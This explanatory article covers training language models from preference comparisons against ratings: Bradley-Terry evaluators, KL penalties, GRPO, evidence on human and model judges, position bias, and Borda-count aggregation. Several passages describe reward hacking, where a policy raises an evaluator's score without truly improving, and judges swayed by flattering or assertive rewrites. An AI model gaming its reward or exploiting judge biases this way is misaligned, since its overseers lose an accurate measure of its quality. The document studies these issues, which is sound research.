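# Training AI systems on comparisons between their own outputs instead of ratings

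## Training a model against a learned evaluator

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a hand-written reward rule. Most of these methods use a second model, the learned evaluator, to make the judgements during training, because training requires far more of them than people could give. Developers can train the system to earn a higher rating from the evaluator, or to produce outputs that the evaluator prefers to others the system could have produced. These two aims often favour the same outputs, but they have different formulas and can rank two systems differently.

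*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Those groups inferred the goal of training from qualitative judgements, such as which of two behaviours is better, whereas earlier researchers had asked people for numerical rewards, or for advice and criticism about particular actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made the comparative approach work with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. The name RLHF came later, and now usually covers ratings, corrections and comments in ordinary language as well as comparisons.

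Developers of language models have since moved much of their reinforcement learning to rewards that a program can compute, for example by checking the answer to a mathematics problem or running tests on code. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that evaluators fitted to people's preferences remain valuable for open-ended work such as counselling and creative writing, where no program can verify quality and no list of criteria can fully capture it. Summarising news articles is roughly this kind of task, and is the example used below. Two summaries of an article can both be accurate, yet a reader may clearly prefer one without being able to state the rule behind that preference.

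### The policy and the evaluator

The model being trained is called the policy, usually written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. This is the probability that the model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces the output $y$ given the prompt $x$. Here $x$ is an article and $y$ is a summary. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a summary is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the article and the tokens before it. The policy is a distribution over possible summaries, so ten runs on the same article can give ten different summaries. Training moves probability from some summaries to others.

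A scalar evaluator takes the article and one summary and returns a number, $r(x,y)$. This number is called the reward when training tries to increase it. A pairwise evaluator takes the article and two summaries and returns a verdict on which is better, or the probability $P(y \succ y' \mid x)$ that $y$ is better. Comparing two scores turns a scalar evaluator into a pairwise one. The reverse is not always possible, because pairwise verdicts can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can reproduce.

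### Fitting scores to comparisons

Suppose that readers have gone through several thousand articles, each with two summaries, and marked the better summary of each pair. The developer wants a scalar evaluator, but the readers supplied no scores. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, bridges the gap with an assumption about how scores produce choices:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

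The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues liken this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings estimates the chance that one player beats the other.

To fit the evaluator, the developer looks for the scores that make the readers' actual choices most probable. With $y^+$ for the summary that a reader preferred and $y^-$ for the one the reader rejected, this means minimising the loss

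$$L(r) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

If the evaluator gives the preferred summary a score of 0.5 and the rejected one 1.5, it assigns the reader's choice a probability of 27%, and the pair adds 1.31 to the loss. If the scores were swapped, the pair would add only 0.31. Each fitting step raises the preferred summary's score relative to the rejected one's, in proportion to one minus the probability the evaluator assigned to the reader's choice, so wrong predictions change the scores most.

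Christiano and colleagues let people declare a tie, which counted as half a vote for each side, and discarded pairs that a person could not compare. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the better option is obvious. Under the plain formula, the chance that a person picks the lower-scoring option shrinks towards zero as the score difference grows.

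The formula contains only a difference of scores for the same prompt, and this leaves part of the evaluator undetermined. Take any function $c(x)$ of the article alone and add it to every score for that article:

$$\big(r(x,y) + c(x)\big) - \big(r(x,y') + c(x)\big) = r(x,y) - r(x,y').$$

When readers compare only summaries of the same article, adding a constant to all the scores for one article changes neither the evaluator's predicted probabilities nor its loss. For example, if the evaluator scores two summaries of an election report 2 and 1, and two summaries of a football report 7 and 6, changing the football scores to −3 and −4 would fit the readers' choices equally well. The comparisons therefore carry no information about whether the football summaries are better than the election summaries. A trained evaluator will still score them all, but the gap between articles comes from the network's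 starting point, its architecture and the way it generalises, not from readers' judgements.

The 2017 experiments had a milder form of the same problem. People compared clips of behaviour that generally began in different situations, so their choices did link scores across situations, but a constant added to the reward at every step of every clip still cancelled out. Christiano and colleagues noted that the position of the rewards was "underdetermined" and rescaled them to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before training the policy.

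### The training step

With a scalar evaluator in hand, the developer can train the policy to raise its expected reward, $J(\theta)$: the average score of the summaries it writes, over all articles. A program cannot simply differentiate the score with respect to the policy's parameters, since a sampled summary is a discrete string of words. Policy-gradient methods get around this by adjusting the probability of each sampled summary:

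$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction to change the parameters to make summary $y$ more probable. It is multiplied by the advantage $A(x,y)$, which sets the size of the change and reverses its direction when negative. In the simplest version, the advantage is the reward itself. The developer samples summaries, scores them, averages the weighted directions, takes a small step along the average, and repeats with the updated policy.

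The evaluator learned from a limited set of summaries, and its scores become less trustworthy as the policy drifts towards text unlike anything in that set. A policy that chases the score far enough may raise it without writing better summaries, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers commonly guard against this with a KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this training:

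$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. If the policy has become twenty times as likely as the reference model to write a summary, the logarithm is about 3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ that summary loses 0.3 points of reward. The policy that maximises this objective gives each summary a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. For a given article, adding $c(x)$ to the scores multiplies all these quantities by the same factor, which cancels when they are normalised to sum to one. The arbitrary constant from the Bradley-Terry fit therefore doesn't change the best policy, though it can make training much noisier.

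Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widespread training method for language models, deals with that noise. For each article the policy writes a group of $G$ summaries, the evaluator scores each of them, and the advantage of summary $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} r_g,$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Four summaries with scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.61. Their advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, so the step makes the best summary more probable, leaves the second alone and makes the other two less probable. Had the evaluator placed this article a hundred points higher, with scores from 100.5 to 102, the advantages would be identical. Some developers drop the division: Baldo and colleagues subtract the mean and stop there, with groups of 16 responses to each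 of 32 prompts per step.

### Comparison as data, as baseline and as objective

Comparisons appear in two places in the account above, the readers' choices and the group mean. They can also appear in the quantity that training maximises.

Ordinary RLHF uses comparisons as data. People compare, the developer fits a scalar evaluator to their choices, and training then maximises the score. The 2017 method worked this way, through a loop of three processes that ran side by side:

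- The policy acted in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to maximise the sum of predicted rewards.
- A program cut clips of one to two seconds from the resulting behaviour and sent pairs of them to a person.
- A further program refitted the reward predictor to all the comparisons so far.

Contractors took three to five seconds to judge an average pair, and the experiments with human feedback used between half an hour and five hours of their time. The simulated robot tasks used 700 human comparisons. Christiano and colleagues trained several predictors and chose the pairs of clips on which they disagreed most, a shortcut that made the results worse in some tasks. Collecting comparisons throughout training mattered more, because fresh judgements kept the policy from exploiting weak points in the predictor. The policy's own objective did not compare clips.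 Each clip earned its predicted reward regardless of what else the policy might have done, and the comparisons were used only to fit the predictor.

Comparison as a baseline is what GRPO's subtraction of the mean amounts to. A baseline is a number $b(x)$ that the training step subtracts from the reward before it computes the update. As long as $b$ does not depend on the summary in question, subtracting it leaves the expected update unchanged, because probabilities always sum to one:

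$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big] = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = b(x)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

Subtracting a baseline reduces the variance of the gradient estimate. Without one, summaries with scores of 102 and 100.5 both have their probabilities pushed up strongly, and only the small difference between the two pushes carries information about quality. The part they share averages out over very many samples, but in a batch of a few hundred it can outweigh the difference. Subtracting the mean reward of the other summaries of the same article removes most of the shared part, along with the arbitrary $c(x)$.

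GRPO's mean includes the summary's own reward, which seems to break the condition on $b$, but the only effect is to scale the update. The result equals the reward minus the mean of the other summaries' rewards, times $(G-1)/G$, so for a group of 16 each update is 15/16 as long and points in the same direction on average. With subtraction alone, training still maximises the policy's expected score, and the other summaries only reduce the noise in estimating that score's slope. Dividing by the standard deviation also gives articles with closely bunched scores more weight than they have in the plain average.

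These uses are easy to combine, so readers can't infer much about a training method from the word "comparison" alone. Baldo and colleagues fit their counselling evaluator to clinical psychologists' preferences and compute each response's advantage relative to its group, so they use comparison both as data and as a baseline. But their policy mainly maximises a scalar score, with added penalties for bad habits.

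Comparison becomes the objective when training maximises the chance of being preferred:

$$J_{\mathrm{pref}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta,\; y' \sim \mu}\big[\,P(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the opponent, the source of the outputs that each candidate is compared with. It might be a fixed collection of summaries by journalists, the model before training, or the policy itself. $J_{\mathrm{pref}}$ is the policy's win rate against that opponent, so its value is meaningful only when the opponent is specified.

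Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, proposed this use in *Optimizing with comparisons*, a post on his AI control blog on Medium. Surviving copies are undated, but the post is most likely from 2015. He suggested training a system directly on a function $C(a,a')$ that is positive when $a$ is the better of two actions. The current model produces both actions, and the gradient passes only through $a$.

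The post also shows that if the comparison function is a difference of scores, $C(a,a') = V(a) - V(a')$, then averaging over the opponent's actions gives the score of $a$ minus a constant baseline, so maximising the new objective is the same as maximising the score. The objective changes only when the comparison function is something other than a plain difference, such as a win or loss or a probability that flattens out near 100%, or when no underlying score exists. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) works in this more general setting. It assumes neither a reward function nor the Bradley-Terry model, and defines the goal as a game between two language models, with a KL penalty to keep them near a reference model.

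Training a model to maximise an evaluator's scores can favour a different style from training it on the evaluator's comparisons. Suppose a plain style of summary scores 1 on every article, while a bold style scores 5 on 40% of articles and 0 on the rest, and the policy cannot predict which articles suit the bold style. The bold style averages 2 points, so maximising the score selects it. If the evaluator instead compares the two styles and always picks the higher-scoring summary, the plain style wins on 60% of articles, so training on those verdicts selects the plain style. If the evaluator reports Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the same scores, the bold style wins again, with a win rate of 55%.

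## Asking for comparisons instead of ratings

A developer collecting preference judgements can ask readers to rate a summary out of 100, for example, or to pick the better of two summaries. The argument for comparisons is that people lack the sense of absolute quality that a rating requires. Ratings do seem to give the developer more information per question, because a rating can take a hundred values instead of two. Researchers have tested both formats on people and on language models.

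### Christiano's argument

In *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano imagines rating a system's action by stating his approval as a number between 0 and 1. He finds this hard because he often has no absolute sense of how good an option is. His opinion depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. A summary that misses one of an article's main points may be good work for a weak model but poor work for a strong one. If raters adjust for the model's ability, the same summary earns a high rating early in training and a low one later. In a comparison, the second output shows the rater something else the system could have done.

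Christiano considers three ways of doing without direct comparisons. One is to spread the ratings over the whole scale, so that any two options with an important difference get clearly different numbers. The ratings must be sensitive to slight differences in quality, or the system has no incentive to make small improvements. They must also be extremely consistent, because the two numbers come from separate judgements. These demands conflict, because raters can apply a scale of "good", "fair" and "poor" consistently, but it is too coarse to show small improvements. On a finer scale, few raters would give the same summary 0.62 every time.

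Ratings can be noisy even when they are right on average. Suppose two summaries deserve 0.62 and 0.60, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The error in the difference between the ratings then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the better summary gets the higher rating 56% of the time. If seeing both summaries together reduces that standard deviation to 0.03, the rater picks the better one 75% of the time. The improvement comes entirely from this assumed reduction in error.

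The evaluator could also inspect the system at length, listing its possible actions and working out its capabilities before giving a rating. Christiano thinks this would work for an evaluator with unlimited time, but not for any real evaluator. The remaining option is to have a critic review each action and make a counterproposal, whose quality affects the rating. He had proposed this himself, and later came to see direct comparison as a simpler version of it. In a direct comparison, one model can produce both actions, so the developer doesn't need a separate critic or a rule about who moves second.

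Christiano considered human feedback the most important application of training on comparisons. He expected that a model predicting which of two outputs a person prefers would be more useful than one predicting the person's scores, especially early in training, when all the outputs are bad. He based this on introspection and ran no experiment.

### Evidence from people

Psychologists have worked with comparisons for about a century. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) traces the practice to the law of comparative judgment, which Louis Thurstone published in 1927. In its most widely used version, each item $i$ has a quality $w_i$, and a person who compares two items perceives the difference in quality plus a random error with a normal distribution:

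$$P(i \succ j) = \Phi\left(\frac{w_i - w_j}{\sigma_o}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_o$ is the standard deviation of the error. A lead of one standard deviation gives the better item an 84% chance of winning. The Bradley-Terry model has the same form, with the logistic function in place of $\Phi$.

The formula does not settle whether comparing is more reliable than rating. One argument is that it cannot be, because anyone with two ratings can work out which is higher, so ratings contain every comparison and more. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They ran seven tasks with 100 people each and randomly assigned each person to rate or compare. To measure errors the same way in both groups, they converted the ratings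 into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when rating | Median time, comparing | Median time, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
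| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing produced fewer errors than rating in all seven tasks and took less time. Shah and colleagues conclude that people do not compare two items by first rating each of them, so the argument about information fails. But the size of the advantage varies greatly. It was only 2 and 5 percentage points for taglines and image relevance, the tasks most like judging summaries. Those two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" is the rate at which people disagreed with each other.

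A lower error rate per answer doesn't guarantee better estimates, because each comparison still carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out the expected squared error per item when a developer estimates the qualities of $d$ items from $n$ judgements. They took the best possible estimator and the worst case for it. If ratings have random errors with standard deviation $\sigma_c$, the error is

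$$\frac{d\,\sigma_c^2}{n}.$$

For comparisons they could only find limits:

$$0.0008\,\kappa\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n} \;\le\; \text{error} \;\le\; \frac{5}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{d\,\sigma_o^2}{n}, \qquad \kappa = \Phi\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\left(1-\Phi\left(\frac{2B}{\sigma_o}\right)\right),$$

where all the qualities lie between $-B$ and $B$. Both formats depend on $d$ and $n$ in the same way. Collecting more judgements therefore reduces the error without changing which format is better, and rating wins when its noise is low enough relative to the noise in comparisons. A later analysis, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), also makes the choice depend only on the two noise levels and the range of qualities.

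The limits are too wide to settle most practical cases. Since $\kappa$ is always below ¼, comparing is guaranteed to be better only if a rating's error is at least nine times as large as a comparison's, and rating is guaranteed to be better only if a rating's error is less than about a seventieth as large. Shah and colleagues instead recommend collecting a few judgements in both formats on items with known answers and measuring the noise.

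They ran such a trial on their own data, repeatedly drawing five raters and five comparers at random and estimating the true values from each group's answers. For distances between cities, comparisons had half the squared error of ratings, 0.17 against 0.33. For spelling mistakes in paragraphs, where the error rates were close, ratings had slightly lower squared error, 0.350 against 0.358, but the gap was far smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons still recovered the order of the paragraphs better, with a rank correlation of 0.28 against 0.13. The order matters more than the amounts to a developer who only needs to know which of two summaries is better.

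Each person in these experiments used only one format. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both ratings and comparisons for the same pairs of chatbot responses. Human annotators rated single responses from 1 to 7, and separately chose between two responses or called them equal. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo did both tasks too. The ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59% of the 500 pairs judged by people and 58% of the 42,000 pairs judged by the model.

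Most of these disagreements are mild. In people's judgments, one format produced a tie and the other a winner on 45% of pairs, and the two formats produced opposite winners on 14%. But where both formats produced a winner, the winners were opposite about a third of the time.

Some of the disagreement between ratings and comparisons is probably noise. Bansal and colleagues found that one annotator's comparison matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, with half credit when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in their table match 63% of the time, so changing the format changed the verdict about as much as changing the annotator did. The ratings and comparisons were also collected independently, so some of the disagreement may arise because different people gave them.

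Bansal and colleagues found signs of a systematic difference between ratings and comparisons. They fitted one evaluator to GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and another to its ratings, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people compared the picks with a reference model's answers, the comparison-based evaluator improved the win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-based one by 5.3. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, respectively. The comparison-based evaluator had an advantage only when the final test also used comparisons. In one example that annotators explained, those comparing responses preferred a dense one because the other was dull, while those rating them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions.

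### Evidence from model judges

Developers now often use a language model as the judge instead of a person or an evaluator trained on people's choices. A model doesn't get tired or remember yesterday's ratings, so Christiano's reasons may not apply, but model judges still have trouble with rating scales.

In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, a draft dated November 2026, Yu tested two Gemini models as judges of text descriptions of simulated moon landings. The models scored 2,046 descriptions from 0 to 10, compared them two at a time, or ranked a whole group. Yu checked their verdicts on 6,792 pairs (823 for direct comparison) against the reward each landing later earned, counting a tie as half correct. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, was right on 57% of pairs when scoring and 65% when comparing. The stronger model, Flash, was right on 55% and 66%. Ranking and direct comparison were 7 to 10.5 percentage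 points more accurate than scoring.

The main problem was ties. Flash gave 731 descriptions a 9 and 274 a 0, so half of the pairs had equal scores. On the pairs it scored differently, its accuracy works out to about 61%, much closer to its accuracy when comparing. When two landings were almost equally good, every format did little better than chance. Yu also notes that the simulation gave no landing bonus to some craft that were standing still on the pad, because their engines were still firing slightly. The judges' instructions did not mention this rule, so the accuracy figures understate how well the judges followed their instructions.

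Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found larger gains with GPT-5 as the judge. Asked to score chatbot responses from 0 to 100, GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, and 59.8% of 7,000 pairs tied. When it compared the same pairs directly, with ties allowed, it called only 3.9% of them ties. Its agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%, counting ties as half correct. GPT-5 had given equal scores to 3,662 pairs for which the reference labels had a winner. When comparing, it chose a side on almost all of these and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could tell apart responses that it had scored the same. Landesberg adds that 500 easy control pairs inflate the overall gain, and that comparing did not always help in stricter tests with four candidates.

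Other results on model judges are mixed. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* reports that in document ranking, Qin and colleagues (2024) improved on scoring by more than 10% on average by asking a model which of two documents was more relevant. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) also found that comparison worked better for judging research papers, but the advantage disappeared after the scores were recalibrated. Comparison had changed where the scores fell on the scale without improving the order of the papers. Developers may therefore get some of the benefit by adjusting the scores they already have, although no adjustment can separate two outputs with the same score.

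The strongest evidence against comparisons comes from Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*. They took pairs of chatbot responses and rewrote the one the judge had rejected to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering, without changing its facts. When the judge evaluated the pairs again, it switched to the rewritten response about 35% of the time when making comparisons, but only 9% of the time when giving scores from 1 to 7.

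These responses had no established correct ranking, so some switches could reflect a real improvement in the writing. A second experiment avoided this problem by having judges assess only whether a response followed formatting instructions, which a program can check. When both responses followed all the instructions, scoring produced ties on 85% to 93% of pairs, depending on the judge, but comparing produced ties on only 2% to 7%, even though the prompt allowed them. When one response broke one or two instructions but sounded more assertive, comparisons became much less accurate, while the accuracy of scores held steady.

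Tripathi and colleagues used four open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They left out OpenAI's GPT models, partly because those models are strongly biased towards one position. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model switched more often than the 3-billion-parameter one (38% against 33%), though more capable judges may still be harder to distract.

These results are compatible with the gains that Yu and Landesberg measured. Christiano asked for judgements that are sensitive to slight differences in quality, but a judge that sees two outputs side by side also notices small differences that it should ignore. If the outputs differ in quality, breaking the tie usually helps, as it did on Landesberg's 3,662 pairs. If they are equally good, there is no correct winner, and the judge may choose based on tone or length. This may happen more often during training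 if the policy starts to write summaries of almost equal quality for the same article.

### Ties and strength of preference

A developer who asks for comparisons also has to decide whether to allow ties. Forcing a choice gives every pair a winner, even when the rater sees no difference. Bansal and colleagues let raters answer "equal", and raters chose it for 31% of pairs. The way ties are counted also affects how reliable the data look. *MindTailor* (2026) cites figures from Zheng and colleagues (2023), who found that two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when a tie counted as a separate answer, and on 81% when both chose a winner. Chance explains part of the difference, because two people who guess will agree more often with two possible answers than with three.

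Bansal and colleagues discarded ties before fitting their evaluator, since the usual Bradley-Terry loss needs a winner. Counting a tie as half a win for each output, as in Christiano's experiments of 2017, keeps the information. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the two scores, a tied pair adds

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(\Delta) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

to the loss. This is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by two points, so each tie pulls the two scores together. Yu recommends allowing ties, and also finds that random mistakes on close pairs do little harm to training. A judge's steady preference for an assertive tone is different, because it favours the same side every time.

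Raters can also say how much better one output is. Christiano's comparison function allows this by taking any value between −1 and 1, but he suspected that raters would find it easiest to give only a win or a loss, perhaps with a tie. Strength labels bring back part of the rating problem, since one rater's "much better" can be another's "slightly better". The problem is smaller here because zero means "no difference" to everyone, so differences in how raters use the scale affect the size of a preference but not its direction.

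Confidence in a preference is different from its strength. A reader may be certain that a summary with one fewer typing error is better, yet think it only slightly better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, however, a high probability of winning always means a large difference in scores. Developers who want probabilities from a model judge can use the ones it assigns to its possible answers, or ask it to state them directly. Landesberg found that asking worked better, as the stated probabilities missed the judge's actual accuracy by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for the answer probabilities.

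### Order of presentation

Model judges may favour an output because of its position. If a judge picks the first of two equally good summaries 70% of the time, and the developer always shows the new policy's summary first, the policy gets a 70% win rate without having improved. Telling the judge to ignore the order is not enough. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) included that instruction in their prompt but still ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the accuracies.

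Swapping works because a preference for a position changes sides when the outputs do. Suppose that the judge's verdict on $a$ against $a'$, with $a$ shown first, is a real difference $D$ plus a bonus $b$ for coming first. With $a'$ first, the verdict in favour of $a'$ is $-D + b$. Half the difference between the two verdicts is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(D + b) - (-D + b)\big] = D.$$

Christiano suggests the same operation to make a comparison function consistent, so that $C(a,a') = -C(a',a)$. When the judge can only name a winner, a verdict that changes with the order of the outputs can be counted as a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did. Some of the ties they recorded for GPT-3.5-Turbo may therefore reflect its position bias rather than equally good outputs.

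Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the number of questions. Choosing the order at random for each pair avoids this and removes the advantage of position on average, though position still adds noise to individual labels. Random order also suits human readers, who might remember their first answer if they saw the same pair again.

### What the rater sees

A prompt can also include an example of a good answer. Shi and colleagues gave 11 open models a reference answer by GPT-4o, a stronger OpenAI model, with explicit instructions on how to use it. The models' average agreement with human choices over five datasets rose from 73.7% to 79.1%, and the models also agreed with each other more often. An earlier prompt that supplied the reference with less guidance reached only 74.0%. References also improved scoring.

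Asking for a ranking of several outputs at once takes fewer questions than asking about each pair. A ranking of eight summaries gives an order for all 28 pairs, and Yu's judges were almost as accurate when ranking a group as when comparing two descriptions. But how a judge orders two outputs can depend on what else is in the group. When Tripathi and colleagues had Llama models rank three responses and then replaced one, the order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and the replacement's position in the list. Ratings depend on what alternatives the rater has in mind, and group rankings bring back some of that dependence.

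The developer also controls how different the two outputs are. Larger differences make the verdict more reliable. In Landesberg's test, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 66% on the smallest gaps in quality to 94% on the largest. But an evaluator learns little from pairs with an obvious winner, because it already predicts most of the answers. Such pairs also give little information about the size of the gap, since a summary that always wins could be ahead by three points or by ten. This is why, in Shah and colleagues' formula, a wider range of qualities makes $\kappa$ smaller and raises the upper limit on the error. The most useful pairs differ enough for the rater to notice, but not so much that the winner is obvious.

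Early training can supply too few pairs that differ clearly. Yu trained a landing policy on Flash-Lite's comparisons, with the extra requirement that the craft land on the left half of the pad. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of pairs with one landing on each side. But a new policy crashes almost every time, so the judge mostly compared two crashes, and in the first trial the policy never learned to land. The descriptions had left out the craft's speed and whether its legs touched the ground. After Yu added these details, the judge was right on 78% of pairs of clearly different crashes, but on only 53% of pairs that were nearly equal. The policy then learned to favour the left side but landed in only 27% of episodes, compared with 92% when the comparisons came from the true objective. Christiano had expected comparisons to help most at this stage. Yu did not train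 a policy on the same judge's scores, so ratings might have done no better.

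## Fitting one evaluator to many people's comparisons

Developers usually collect comparisons from many people and fit one evaluator to all of them. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes that every reader's choice comes from the same scores plus random error, so it treats any disagreement between readers as random error. But readers can also disagree because they want different things, which probably explains part of the disagreement that Bansal and colleagues found between annotators.

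Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a person's choice but is missing from the evaluator's input, such as the person's identity or the instructions a labeller worked under. The evaluator still has to give each output one score, so fitting it combines people's preferences by some rule, whether or not the developer chose that rule.

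### Three summaries and two winners

Suppose summary A of an article is brief, B is detailed, and C is a slightly clumsier version of B. 60% of readers want brevity and rank the summaries A, B, C. The other 40% want detail and rank them B, C, A. A beats B by 60% to 40% and beats C by the same margin, while everyone prefers B to C. Each summary's average win rate against the other two is 0.6 for A, 0.7 for B and 0.2 for C.

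Now suppose the developer samples the three pairs equally often and fits a Bradley-Terry evaluator. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to each score is zero, which gives one equation for each summary $x$:

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big) = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \succ y).$$

The left side adds up the shares of readers that the scores predict will prefer $x$ to each rival, and the right side adds up the actual shares. The fitted scores must make these totals equal, but their predictions for individual pairs can be wrong. With A's score set to 0, the solution is 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C.

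| Pair | Readers who prefer the first | Prediction of the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

The evaluator ranks B first and predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, although most readers prefer A. More data would not correct this. A would need a higher score than B to match the first row, and B would need a much higher score than C because everyone prefers B to C. The scores would then predict that A almost always beats C.

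Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores follow the average win rates for any number of outputs and any kind of hidden context. Ranking by average win rate amounts to the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. With three summaries, each reader's ranking gives two points to the top summary, one to the middle and none to the last. A averages 1.2 points, B 1.4 and C 0.4, each twice its average win rate.

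The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, evenly sampled pairs and an evaluator that can give each output any score. A neural network shares what it learns between similar outputs, so it may follow the Borda count only approximately. Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran a simulation with options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, and those above 0.8 were worth either double their number or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. Each option's average worth was therefore its number, but the fitted scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 below option 0.5.

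Pooling preserves the ranking if the hidden context changes each output's value by an independent random amount drawn from the same well-behaved distribution. Many careless errors are like this. A taste for brevity is different because it raises the value of short outputs and lowers the value of long ones for the same readers.

### Arguments for A and for B

The case for A is that a majority prefers it to each alternative, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. 60% of readers prefer a policy that always writes A to one that always writes B, and removing C from the data does not change that. The case for B is that every reader ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last.

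A developer who wants the highest average benefit needs to know how much readers like each summary. If each reader's favourite scores 1, their least favourite scores 0, and the brevity readers give B a score of $s$, then A averages 0.6 and B averages $0.4 + 0.6s$. B is therefore better whenever $s$ is above one third, but the rankings are the same whether $s$ is high or low. If the brevity readers like B almost as much as A, choosing A gives an average of 0.6 when B would give nearly 1. If they hardly value B, choosing B gives about 0.4 when A would give 0.6.

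If $s$ is one half and the detail readers also put their middle summary at one half, the average values are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2, which equal the win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the general result that an output's Borda count is its average percentile across each person's own ranking of the outputs. The Borda count therefore measures average benefit well when everyone's values are evenly spread, but gives too little weight to people for whom one output is far better or worse than the rest.

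The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the brevity readers all claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5. A would stay at 0.6 and come first, as those readers wanted.

### Dependence on the sampled pairs

B's lead comes entirely from its wins over C. If the data contain only A and B, the evaluator puts A first. Adding C, a clumsier version of B that nobody ranks first, moves B to the top.

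The mix of pairs matters even when the set of outputs stays the same. If $n(x,y)$ is the number of times the developer asks about a pair, the fit satisfies

$$\sum_{y \neq x} n(x,y)\Big[P(x \succ y) - \sigma\big(r(x) - r(y)\big)\Big] = 0,$$

so frequent rivals count for more. In the example, A moves ahead of B once readers see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. No reader has changed their mind.

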